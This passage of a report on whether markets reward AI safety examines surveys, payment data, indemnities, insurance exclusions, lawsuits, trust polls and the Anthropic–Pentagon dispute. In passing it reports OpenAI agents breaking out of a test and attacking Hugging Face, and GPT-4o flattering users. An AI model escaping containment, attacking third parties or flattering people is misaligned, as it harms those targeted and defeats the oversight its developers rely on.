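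Tsoy also considers several competing providers and finds that they charge lower fees but do the same amount of safety work. This result depends on firms pairing up with providers before anyone invests in safety, so a provider cannot attract customers by offering a safer AI model. Tsoy's economic model is therefore much better evidence about competition between a developer's customers than about competition between developers.

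Tsoy limits the model to everyday errors, excluding catastrophic risks, and assumes that safety training never makes an AI model less useful. That assumption is reasonable for training that stops a chatbot from inventing refund rules, but not for safeguards like GPT-6 Astra's, which also blocked legitimate security work.

### What business customers check

A safer model earns its developer more only if buyers notice the difference and care about it. The best independent evidence comes from *AI Adoption Research*, for which Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology commissioned a survey of 3,500 businesses in early 2025, followed by 100 longer interviews. The most common difficulties in using AI safely were keeping data secure and making sure outputs were accurate. Most businesses said their concerns had not stopped or delayed their use of AI.

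Many of them managed the risk by checking the model's work. Among businesses that used AI, 84% reported at least some human input or checking, and 67% reported a significant amount. Checking reduces what a business would pay for a more reliable model. It was easier in early 2025, when only 7% of these businesses used agents. People have much less opportunity to check each action when an agent takes hundreds in an hour, so businesses that use agents have more reason to pay for reliability.

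In surveys, buyers choosing a supplier rate the security of their data about as highly as price. In Futurum's *AI Expertise Beats Price* (2025), 52% of 876 decision-makers chose experience with AI as a criterion, 51% data handling and privacy, 45% price and only 17% expertise in regulatory compliance. Futurum is an analyst firm that also helps technology companies with their marketing, so it is not a disinterested source. But Verdantix's *Global Corporate Survey 2026*, based on 306 executives, also found that buyers prioritized security, along with how well a product connects to their other systems. In an informal Gartner poll of 70 people, 36% chose performance and accuracy as their top priority after cost, and 23% chose privacy and security.

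In most of these surveys, security means protecting the customer's own data. None of the criteria in Futurum's or Gartner's results concerns harm to people outside the business, such as the victims of a hacker who uses the same model. Reliability probably counts as performance, so it is one of the few kinds of safety that businesses rank near the top.

Nobody appears to have measured how many business buyers read system cards. Public bodies sometimes ask for their own documents. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026) examines a factsheet that local governments can require from AI vendors, and its interviewers asked vendors whether the paperwork might deter them from bidding. A town that demands more information than other buyers could receive fewer bids. A very large customer has more influence, but it may want fewer safeguards, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic.

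### What they buy

Payment records show what businesses do, which may differ from what they report in surveys. Ramp, which handles business spending, tracks payments to AI developers by more than 85,000 American businesses (Benaich, 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*). Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, reports that in October 2026, 44.8% of these businesses paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 6.3% paid xAI, which Ramp lists as SpaceXAI. These figures count a business that buys one subscription the same as one that spends millions.

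Only 56.8% of the businesses paid for any AI, so at least 28.6%, or half of those that bought AI, must have paid both Anthropic and OpenAI in the same month. This helps to reconcile two accounts of how easily businesses change supplier. Begeek's *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels* (2026) concludes from Ramp's data that they switch readily, depending on performance, price and rules about data. *IBM reveals 71% of firms can't switch AI vendors* describes a survey in which most of 1,000 executives found it difficult to replace their main supplier. A business that already pays two developers can move some of its work from one to the other without replacing either.

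There is little sign that business customers punished OpenAI for the Hugging Face incident, in which its agents broke out of a test. Its share was 39% in May, before the incident, and 40.6% in October. The comparison is crude, because OpenAI released Astra in between and some customers may have cut their spending without leaving. xAI gained 2.2 percentage points in October alone. Kharazian attributes xAI's rise to a good coding product, a popular consumer agent and plentiful computing power, and does not mention safety.

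Kharazian finds that 1% of the businesses in the sample account for 80% of its spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. Most of those businesses are venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department. The commercial reward for safety therefore depends heavily on what software engineers want, such as an agent that doesn't delete a database.

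Customer service grew from 0.8% of that spending in June to 13.3% in October. Businesses that use models for customer service are more like Tsoy's travel agencies, because their own customers see the models' mistakes. But Kharazian expects them to favour cheaper, faster models over the most capable ones, and the average price of a million tokens fell by 21% in a month. A developer that competes for this work mainly on price has less money to spend on making its models reliable.

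### Who pays when a model fails

A business can ask its supplier for an indemnity, a promise to cover certain losses. In Tsoy's model, how the provider and the firms divide an existing liability doesn't affect safety. If the provider has to pay for accidents, it raises its fees by the same amount, and the total cost of an accident stays the same. Adding a new liability, however, gives both sides more to gain from preventing accidents, although it also makes the business less profitable, which reduces what they will invest.

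This reasoning assumes that both sides know how often the model fails and can afford to pay for the failures. A small business that does not know the failure rate cannot demand a lower fee in return for accepting the risk. For such a customer, a developer's willingness to pay for failures would be evidence that the model is reliable, because the promise would be expensive if the model failed often.

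Developers and other AI vendors seldom guarantee that their products match their documentation. Stanford Law School's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* cites a study in which only 17% of AI contracts did so, compared with 42% of contracts for online software in general. Law Journal Newsletters (2025) found in the same data that vendors commonly capped their liability and made weak commitments on legal compliance. IAPP's *Contracting around AI* notes that more expensive business plans offer higher liability caps, so customers who pay more are better protected.

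Courts tend to look first to the business that used the AI when assigning liability. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website's chatbot misinformed him about refunds. Honigman's *AI insurance gap* argues that courts and regulators increasingly hold the business using the AI responsible for failures, though they generally require some fault on its part. The business therefore often bears the loss even though it has the least control over the model. The loss reaches the developer only indirectly, when the customer negotiates a lower fee or moves its work elsewhere.

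### Lawsuits over harm to users

Ordinary users cannot negotiate terms, but they and their governments can sue. On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states used the same lawyers and much of the same text. They mainly allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially to parents, when it was harmful. They allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and either helped with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them.

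The states also make claims about OpenAI's agents, citing the company's own disclosures about the Hugging Face incident. Iowa has a separate claim over how OpenAI tests the agents. Florida had sued in June, so nine state courts will consider many of the same questions. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that British Columbia sued in September. OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted states to make policies for the entire industry, "not just one company".

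Private plaintiffs filed five more suits in the same week. One is a proposed class action about children's data. The advocacy group Tech Justice Law and its partners filed the other four on behalf of people who say OpenAI's products harmed them. The group had already brought a dozen similar cases in California, where courts have combined many of them.

Losing the states' lawsuits could be expensive for OpenAI. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, notes that the suits followed an $18 billion settlement by Meta over children's safety. The same sum would be more than four months of OpenAI's revenue. A much smaller settlement is more likely, if the states win anything, because only eight states are suing OpenAI, while 42 attorneys general took part in the 2023 litigation against Meta, and OpenAI's product is newer and has a shorter record of harm.

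The states' main argument concerns both what OpenAI said about its product and how the product behaved. In Bernard and Hendrix's summary, the evidence for a "façade of safety" includes OpenAI's nonprofit origins and its unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research. This argument gives safety promises some of the legal force they otherwise lack, since a company that breaks one may have to answer for it in court. It also gives developers a reason to promise less, because the states could not have cited that pledge against a rival that never made one. The states also drew part of their case about agents from OpenAI's own account of its failure.

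Some product changes have closely followed legal pressure. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, and the company introduced parental controls within about five weeks. Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters, faced several suits over harm to teenagers and stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations in November 2025. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with several families in January 2026. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger guardrails, in August 2026, two months after Florida sued.

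The timing of these changes is not enough to separate the effect of the suits from the effects of bad publicity or pressure from legislators, and OpenAI may have planned some of the features earlier. The parental controls are the strongest evidence that the suits had an effect, because they came so soon after a suit about the same kind of harm. These suits have identifiable victims, whose families can show a court what the chatbot wrote. The changes were also mostly for teenagers, who have the most sympathetic claims.

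### What insurers exclude

Insurance can give a company a financial reason to prevent rare accidents. A business that might ignore a loss it expects once in 50 years has to pay its premium every year, and taking precautions can lower that premium. Insurers can also refuse to cover careless customers. Many cyber insurers, for example, now ask businesses to protect their accounts with more than a password.

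For most of the time that businesses have used AI, insurers neither priced its risks nor excluded them. Standard policies covered some AI losses because their wording did not mention AI, which lawyers call "silent AI" (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). In January 2026, the organisation that writes standard policy wording for much of the American insurance industry published optional exclusions for generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three that insurers can add to a general liability policy, which pays when a business injures someone or damages their property.

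| Form | What it excludes when generative AI is the cause |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (such as defamation) |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under cover for products and completed work |

These forms apply mainly to businesses that use AI. Lyons gives the example of a faulty AI vision system that passes an entire defective production run. A human inspector might have missed one bad unit, but the system's error produces thousands of identical claims at once, and insurers have little history to base a price on. Errors in a frontier model could spread further, because thousands of businesses may use the same model.

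It isn't clear how many policies now contain the exclusions. Jergler reported in July that more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use them, but that the extent of their use would become clear only as customers renewed their policies. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that by November the exclusions were spreading through both general and professional liability policies. Many other policies don't mention AI, and *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports a warning that this could lead to disputes over claims.

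An exclusion leaves the loss with the business, which should make it more willing to pay for a safer model. But the business has to know about the exclusion, and Lucas reports that most brokers' clients have not checked for one. An exclusion also removes the insurer's reason to inspect how a business uses AI or reward it for being careful. Honigman points out that an indemnity from an AI vendor may be worth little if the vendor has no insurance to pay for it. This is a bigger concern when the vendor is a small company building on a frontier model than when it is a developer with billions in cash.

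In *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026), the chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh says that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty". Brokers earn money by arranging cover, so Marsh has an interest in narrower exclusions, but the concern is reasonable because so much software contains some AI. Lyons compares AI to hacking 20 years ago, which insurers excluded from standard policies before building a large market in separate cyber cover. If the same happens with AI, insurers could again ask for precautions, such as limits on what an agent can do without approval.

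### Harm that nobody charges to the developer

All of these pressures weaken when each victim loses only a little. A chatbot that slightly worsens the judgement of a hundred million people may do more total harm than one that causes a few terrible accidents, but hardly anyone would notice their own loss, let alone sue over it. State attorneys general can sue on behalf of everyone, and the October complaints mention harm to critical thinking. But a court would find that harm far harder to measure than the harm from bad tax advice, and an A/B test might record the chatbot's behaviour as a success.

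Other victims lose a great deal but cannot tell which developer to blame. A company that suffers a cyberattack may never learn whether the attacker used AI, and if so, whose. It has no contract with the developer, and the attacker chose the model, preferring the one with the weakest safeguards. Hugging Face could identify the developer responsible for the attack on it, but in that case OpenAI was running the agents itself. When a criminal runs the model, the developer may be the only one with records that connect the model to the attack, and the developer has little financial reason to look for them.

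Choi and colleagues' liability rule is hard to apply to catastrophes because the cause might be obvious but the developer could not pay for the damage. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion of damage, an expected harm of $10 billion a year. A developer worth $1.25 trillion, the valuation that OpenAI has been seeking, cannot lose more than that, so its own expected loss is at most $1.25 billion a year. Even if a court would hold it liable for all the damage, the developer would leave seven eighths of the expected harm out of its calculation.

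## How users judge developers, and whether they switch

Customers can leave a developer long before anyone has reason to sue it. This pushes developers to be careful only if customers can tell which developers are careful, and if enough customers choose on that basis. In 2026 most Americans had no opinion of several leading developers. A boycott of ChatGPT that began in February sent a rival to the top of Apple's app chart, but ChatGPT was back in first place by March 9.

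### What surveys mean by trust

Trusting a company means depending on it without being able to check everything it does. In a widely used model from 1995, the management scholars Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman divided the judgement behind trust into ability, integrity and goodwill. Someone may trust ChatGPT to fix a spreadsheet (ability) but doubt that OpenAI is honest about its models' faults (integrity) or cares what happens to its users (goodwill). People can judge ability from daily use, but they have much less evidence about integrity and goodwill, which matter more for safety work that outsiders never see.

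Pollsters use "trust" for all of these judgements. Morning Consult's *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) covers individual brands and AI companies in general. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) and YouGov (2026) cover accuracy. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers the people who run AI companies, and Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) covers businesses that use AI, most of which do not develop it. The table gives their results for American adults. Net trust is the share of people who trust a company minus the share who distrust it.

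| Source | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Laughlin | Whether ten AI brands do the right thing | Average net trust of +8.5 |
| Laughlin | Whether AI companies use AI responsibly | Net trust of −14 |
| YouGov | Whether ChatGPT is accurate (AI users only) | Net score of +30 |
| Verasight | Whether AI tools give accurate information | 45% trust them to |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Leaders of AI companies | 24% have some or a lot of trust |
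| Gallup | Whether businesses use AI responsibly | 27% have some or a lot of trust |

The first two figures come from the same report but differ by more than 22 points, so someone could quote one as evidence that Americans trust AI companies and the other as evidence that they don't.

The American Customer Satisfaction Index measures how satisfied customers are with a product, but people have misreported its scores as trust scores. A customer can be very satisfied with a chatbot and still think that its developer hides problems.

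### Which developers people trust

Morning Consult asks people every day whether they trust a brand to do the right thing, and collects between 700 and 5,000 answers per brand each month. The table combines answers from March and April 2026, except for the change column, which compares April 2026 with April 2025. The last column is calculated from the others and leaves out people with no view.

| Brand | Trust | Distrust | No view | Net trust | Change in a year | Trust among people with a view |
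|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 38% | 15% | 47% | +23 | +6.0 | 72% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 37% | 16% | 47% | +21 | −0.6 | 70% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 23% | 44% | +9 | −2.2 | 58% |
| Anthropic | 17% | 9% | 73% | +8 | +1.4 | 65% |
| Meta AI | 38% | 30% | 32% | +8 | −5.0 | 56% |
| xAI | 9% | 11% | 80% | −2 | −5.5 | 45% |

Anthropic and Meta AI have the same net trust for different reasons. Most people have heard enough about Meta to have an opinion, and they are divided. Nearly three quarters have no view of Anthropic, but those who have one are fairly positive. A low net score can therefore mean that a company is unpopular or that it is little known.

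The ranking also compares products with companies. Gemini is a product, while OpenAI is a company whose product, ChatGPT, has a separate net trust score of +18. Gemini leads OpenAI by 14 points but leads ChatGPT by only 5. People seem to trust the chatbot they use more than the company behind it, as one would expect if they judge mainly by ability.

Gemini's rise is the largest change in the table, but safety probably doesn't explain it. In a 2025 study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters checked four AI assistants' answers to questions about the news. They found a significant problem in 45% of all answers and in 76% of Gemini's, mostly because of poor sourcing. Google has improved Gemini since then. It has also exposed far more people to the brand, which YouGov mentions as background to Gemini's growing popularity.

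xAI's fall probably does reflect a judgement about harm. For Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), 1,087 adults answered open-ended questions aloud. One question described how xAI's chatbot, Grok, had created and shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women, many without their consent, and more than 23,000 of children. About a third of respondents expressed outrage or disgust, the most common reaction, and 13% had not heard about the incident. However, people's views of Grok depended heavily on what they already thought of Elon Musk, and some of xAI's lost trust may have had more to do with its owner than its product.

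Anthropic does far better in polls that leave out people who do not know it. Axios (2026) reported that Anthropic ranked 15th for reputation among the 100 companies most visible to Americans, while OpenAI ranked 68th. The Harris Poll (2026), which conducted the survey, asked people to rate only companies they were familiar with, and about 325 people rated each one. It collected the ratings between February 13 and March 3, 2026, so some people answered while Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was in the news. The ranking is good evidence of Anthropic's reputation among people who follow the news about it, but not of what the average user thinks.

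### Distrust that does not reduce use

When Morning Consult asked Americans which statements about AI companies they agreed with, only 13% chose "upfront about the limitations and potential risks of their products". Even the most popular positive statement, that the companies make information easier to find, got 31%, so the other 87% don't necessarily think the companies are hiding something. But 33% agreed that the companies dismiss or downplay legitimate concerns.

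Many people are also suspicious when AI companies ask for regulation. Verasight found that 43% of respondents thought the companies proposed rules mainly to benefit themselves, for instance by blocking competitors, while 9% thought they did so mainly to protect the public. A developer that calls for stricter rules therefore can't expect most of the public to give it credit.

Low trust in AI brands has not stopped people from using AI. Laughlin reports that the share of Americans who use chatbots rose from 31% in May 2024 to 49% in April 2026. Average net trust in AI brands rose to a peak of about 12 in October 2025, then fell to 8.5 while use kept growing. Generation Z has the lowest net trust, at 4.1, compared with 17.7 for millennials, yet younger people are more likely than older people to use AI. In Verasight's survey, only 16% of people under 30 never used AI tools, compared with 34%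 of those 65 and over.

A developer can lose trust without losing customers. One explanation is that people can use a product they distrust if they check its answers or avoid telling it anything private. Americans do trust themselves to use AI responsibly, by a margin of 16 points. Others may use AI because their school or employer expects it.

Trust also varies by political party, for reasons that have little to do with safety practices. In March and April 2026, net trust in AI brands was 18.8 among Republicans and 10.9 among Democrats. Axios reports that OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. Anthropic's scores differed by 1 point. Republicans and Democrats use the same models with the same safeguards, so politics must explain much of OpenAI's gap.

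The differences between countries are even larger. ChatGPT's net trust is 80 in Nigeria, 73 in India, 21 in Japan, 18 in the United States, 11 in Britain and 3 in Canada. Over the year to April 2026, it rose in most countries for which Laughlin gives a trend, but fell in the United States, Canada and Australia. A developer that sells worldwide therefore faces less pressure from distrust than American polls suggest.

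### Reliability in daily use

People learn about a developer's ability mostly by using its products. Outages are the easiest failures to notice. In June 2025, after a routine server update went wrong, ChatGPT worked poorly or not at all for more than ten hours. Users could tell immediately, without expert help, and could open another chatbot, so competition should work well against this kind of failure.

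Wrong answers are harder to notice, because people often ask a chatbot about things they do not know. YouGov's accuracy scores show how much people rely on reputation instead. Among Americans who use AI, ChatGPT's net score for accuracy is 30.3, Gemini's is 25.3 and Claude's is 14.4. But only 59% of these people have heard of Claude, and among those who have, its score is 24.3. Much of Claude's apparent disadvantage therefore comes from people who have not heard of it.

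A gradual loss of quality is harder still to identify. In August 2025, users began complaining that Claude had become worse, and some suspected that Anthropic was secretly running a cheaper version. That September, Anthropic confirmed that responses had deteriorated and blamed three bugs. One sent some requests to servers set up for much longer documents. It affected 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model at first, but a later change to how Anthropic distributed its traffic raised this to 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of those who used Claude's coding tool during this period had at least one request go to the wrong kind of server. Another bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the third sometimes made a model miss the most likely next word.

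Anthropic wrote that it never reduces quality because of high demand. Users had correctly noticed a fault in the product, but they couldn't tell whether it was a bug or a deliberate cut, so they had to take the company's word about its integrity. Anthropic was slow to find the cause because its own tests had missed the decline and its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations users complained about. It promised to run more sensitive tests continuously on the systems customers use.

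Users can also object when a developer replaces a model with a safer one. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. By OpenAI's measurements, GPT-5 gave sycophantic answers to fewer than 6% of prompts designed to elicit them, down from 14.5%. Many users hated the change. Some had built their work around GPT-4o, and others had become attached to its personality. Within about a day, Sam Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying customers, and a week later OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer.

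OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. It reported that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, though that could have been hundreds of thousands of people. The protest worked quickly because the users knew exactly what they had lost and many of them were paying. But the model they wanted back had flattered people. Pressure from users makes developers supply what users like, which in this case partly conflicted with safety.

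### Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms

The best real test of whether users act on their judgements about developers began as a dispute over a military contract. Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security customers, but its contracts still prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion.

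On February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until 5:01 p.m. on February 27 to accept. Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth declared it a supply chain risk (Hendrix, 2026, *A Timeline of the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*). The Pentagon later ordered its staff to remove Claude from its systems within 180 days.

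Hours after the government acted, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reports that the department had agreed to limits similar to Anthropic's. But eWeek's *Claude Overtakes ChatGPT in US App Store Amid Pentagon AI Dispute* reports that the contract also allowed "all lawful purposes", subject to existing laws on intelligence and rules on human control. Critics thought this left room for surveillance of Americans. The public terms did not make clear whether the Pentagon had softened its position or OpenAI had accepted weaker wording.

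Axios concluded that when one company refuses on safety grounds, another is likely to step in. Anthropic's refusal cost it a $200 million contract and did not stop the military from using AI. The military was still using Claude in the war against Iran in early March, while the Pentagon was preparing to remove it.

### The boycott of ChatGPT

Customers reacted within a day. An Instagram account called "quitGPT" gained about 10,000 followers, and a Reddit post urging people to cancel ChatGPT got 30,000 upvotes. Some users posted screenshots of cancelled subscriptions. Using estimates from the market research firm Sensor Tower, *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) found that Americans deleted the ChatGPT app almost four times as often on February 28 as on the day before. Over the four days to March 3, the rate was about three times the previous month's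 average. One-star reviews rose nearly ninefold in a day.

Meanwhile, Claude's American downloads rose by 37% on February 27 and by another 51% the next day, when Claude reached first place among free apps in Apple's American store. On March 2, more Americans downloaded Claude than ChatGPT for the first time, according to Sensor Tower. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic said more than a million people signed up each day that week and that Claude was the top AI app in more than 20 countries.

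These percentages make the boycott look bigger than it was. Sensor Tower did not publish the number of people who deleted ChatGPT, and deleting an app does not cancel a subscription. OpenAI had about 900 million weekly users and 50 million subscribers at the time, according to 9to5Mac. If everyone who upvoted the Reddit post had cancelled a subscription, OpenAI would have lost 0.06% of its subscribers. The number of Americans using the ChatGPT app fell by 13% on that Saturday, but some of this may have been the usual weekend dip. Lee puts the fall at only 2% compared with a week earlier. Worldwide, daily use of ChatGPT rose on the following Monday.

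The download estimates also conflict. Sensor Tower estimates that ChatGPT's American downloads fell by 5% on March 1, while Similarweb, another research firm, estimates that ChatGPT's downloads rose by 3.7%. Digiday's *In graphic detail* gives Similarweb's totals for that day as about 312,000 for ChatGPT and 186,000 for Claude. Both firms report that Claude's downloads rose sharply, so the evidence that people tried Claude is stronger than the evidence that they avoided ChatGPT.

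OpenAI responded within days, although the public backlash had barely affected its total number of users. Altman wrote that "we shouldn't have rushed to get this out on Friday" and announced a contract amendment under which the Pentagon would not use OpenAI's systems for domestic surveillance of Americans, as reported in eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract*. He also called the government's treatment of Anthropic a "very bad decision". Customers were not the only source of pressure, since some OpenAI employees had publicly supported Anthropic's limits.

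### How long the shift lasted

ChatGPT was back at the top of Apple's chart by March 9, according to TBPN Digest (2026). On its best days, Claude had about a million downloads, while ChatGPT had averaged nearly two million a day over the previous month.

App charts measure new downloads, so they don't show whether the people who came to Claude stayed. Payment records are better evidence. The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026) describes an analysis of card payments by 28 million American consumers, which found that the number paying for Claude grew by 75% between January and June. Many of the new customers may have come for reasons other than the refusal. An earlier analysis of the same card data, which TechCrunch published and BusinessGhana's *Claude subscriptions are rising* reproduced, also credits Anthropic's Super Bowl commercials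 and the popularity of its coding tool. Claude had already climbed from 131st place in Apple's chart on January 30 to the top ten by February 13, two weeks before the refusal.

Surveys show a much smaller change among users in general. When YouGov asked people who use AI which tool they prefer, Claude's share rose by 0.8 percentage points between February and July, while Gemini's rose by 6.8 and ChatGPT's fell by 5.9. This is compatible with the growth in Claude's paying customers, because Claude started from a small base. If anger about the Pentagon contract had caused most of ChatGPT's decline, Claude would probably have gained more than Gemini, which had no part in the dispute. ChatGPT was also losing share before the boycott. Its share of use among the seven largest chatbot apps in the United States fell from 57% to 42% between August 2025 and February 2026, according to figures from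 the research firm Apptopia cited by Digiday.

Opinion of OpenAI fell more than opinion of Anthropic rose. Pulsar, which analyses online conversations, scored how positively people talked about each company from 0 to 100. After the dispute, Anthropic's score rose from 61.2 to 63.9, while OpenAI's fell from 55.5 to 49.3. If this pattern is common, a developer has more to gain from avoiding a scandal than from making a principled stand. But a single week of online conversation is weak evidence, and people who post about AI companies are not typical users.

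The public also rewarded Anthropic the same week it weakened its promise to pause training. Digiday concluded that the public was responding to "the fight it can see — not the fine print it can't". Refusing a contract is a simple story with a hero and a villain, while understanding the change to Anthropic's safety framework meant comparing two long policy documents. The change probably mattered more than the refusal for how Anthropic would handle a dangerous model.

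### The court rulings

Anthropic sued in California on March 9. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for criticising government views. CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic* (2026) reports that Lin permanently barred the administration from enforcing the measures. She found no "articulable basis to believe that Anthropic would actually sabotage its model" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*).

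The Pentagon had also labelled Anthropic a risk under a separate procurement law, and Anthropic challenged that decision in Washington. An appeals court upheld the decision on September 25 by two votes to one. The majority wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing military tasks (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The dissenting judge argued that a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not the kind of risk the law covers (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). The ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and out of contractors' work for it, but Lin's order against the other measures remains in effect.

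Anthropic then asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). On November 20, before the court had decided, Morse (2026) argued from the court's past decisions in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* that it would probably agree.

The lost contract was small for Anthropic, which took in $200 million in little more than a day at its third-quarter rate. Losing work from defence contractors could cost it more, but nobody has published a figure. Anthropic still went public in November with a record share sale. The same refusal might have ruined a company with less revenue or fewer customers outside government.

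### Whether people would pay for safety

The dispute is a poor test of demand for safer AI. It was about Anthropic refusing particular uses of its model, not about how well the two companies tested their products. People may also have been reacting to Trump or the war, or may have disliked military contracts in general. A better test would offer people a choice between two assistants that differ only in safety, at a range of prices.

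In a similar British experiment published in 2020, Shane Johnson and colleagues asked people to choose between internet-connected devices, such as televisions and thermostats, some of which carried a security label. People were more likely to choose labelled devices and were willing to pay more for them. This suggests that buyers value safety when it is clearly labelled at the moment of purchase. But the choices were hypothetical, and the label concerned the buyer's own security, not the safety of strangers.

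### What limits users' influence

Users can't reward a careful developer they haven't heard of. Verasight found that by June 2026, after the boycott and the Super Bowl commercials, 51% of Americans had heard of Claude, compared with 90% for ChatGPT. Only 9% of those who knew of any AI tool had used Claude in the past 30 days. When Slingshot Strategies asked people about six AI companies by name, most had little to say because they didn't know enough to tell the companies apart. Several praised Anthropic's limits on military use and surveillance without being prompted. When a later question described the refusal, people from both parties praised it.

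Even users who know and care that a developer has weakened a safeguard may not leave, so widespread concern can do the developer little commercial harm. As an invented example, suppose that 10% of users hear about the change, half of those object, and a fifth of the objectors leave. The developer loses 1% of its users. If the safeguard would have driven away 2% by irritating them, the developer gains by weakening it.

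Anyone can install another chatbot for free in a minute. The main drawback of switching is losing whatever the old one remembers about a person's projects, preferences and earlier conversations. Anthropic has tried to reduce this loss with a feature that imports memories from other chatbots, which Lee suggests may have helped Claude during the boycott. Switching will take more work as assistants take on longer tasks and connect to people's email and calendars. Even the Pentagon, which had declared Claude a security risk, allowed up to 180 days to replace it.

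Many people use several assistants rather than choosing one. In Verasight's survey, people who had used any AI tool in the past month had used about two on average. Someone who downloads Claude in protest may therefore keep ChatGPT as well. Using both makes it easier to move gradually to the better product, but it also means that a surge in one company's downloads may do its rival little harm. Google and Microsoft build their assistants into products people already have, so many users never actively choose a developer.

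Users cannot observe most safety work, and this is the hardest problem to fix. Experts publish ratings of developers, but users have to find and trust them. In the California case, government lawyers argued that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Defense Department cannot evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware. The lawyers had an interest in saying so, but if the claim is even partly true, ordinary customers almost certainly cannot evaluate the models themselves.

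To customers, a developer that spends heavily on safety work they can't see looks the same as one that only advertises safety. The careful developer has higher costs and can't charge more, so competition for users gives it little reason to keep spending on that work.

People who distrust every developer have nobody to switch to, but they can still ask the government to act. In September 2026, 86% of Americans told Quinnipiac that they supported making AI developers meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. In Verasight's poll, 89% wanted companies to publish the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems. When Verasight asked whom people trusted more to decide whether one of Anthropic's models was safe, 30% chose the government, 14% chose Anthropic, and 56% said they did not know enough to have an opinion. Yet Laughlin found that Americans trust the federal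 government to use AI responsibly even less than they trust AI companies to do so. They seem to want the government to oversee AI companies more than they want it to use their products.

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) found in a 2023 national survey that support for restrictions on AI was lower among people who trusted AI companies more and higher among people who trusted the government more. The survey can't show that distrust of AI companies causes people to want regulation. But if distrust does have that effect, a developer that loses the public's trust may keep its customers but still face stricter laws, which would also bind its more careful rivals.

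## What developers disclose and how outsiders rate them

Safer AI models could disappear from the market if buyers cannot tell them from less safe ones. The economist George Akerlof described the general problem in 1970, using second-hand cars as his example.

Suppose a safe model costs $100 a year per customer to provide and an unsafe one costs $60. Customers would pay $120 for a model they knew was safe and $70 for one they knew was unsafe. If they can't tell the difference and think half of all models are safe, they will pay the average, $95. The developer of an unsafe model then makes $35 on each customer, while the developer of a safe one loses $5 and has to leave the market or cut its safety work. Once customers realise this, the price falls to $70 and nobody offers a safe model, even though customers would have paid $20 more than one costs to provide.

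If customers thought more than 60% of models were safe, they would pay over $100, and careful developers could cover their costs. But each careful developer could make another $40 per customer by quietly dropping its safety work, so this situation would probably not last.

### What makes a signal credible

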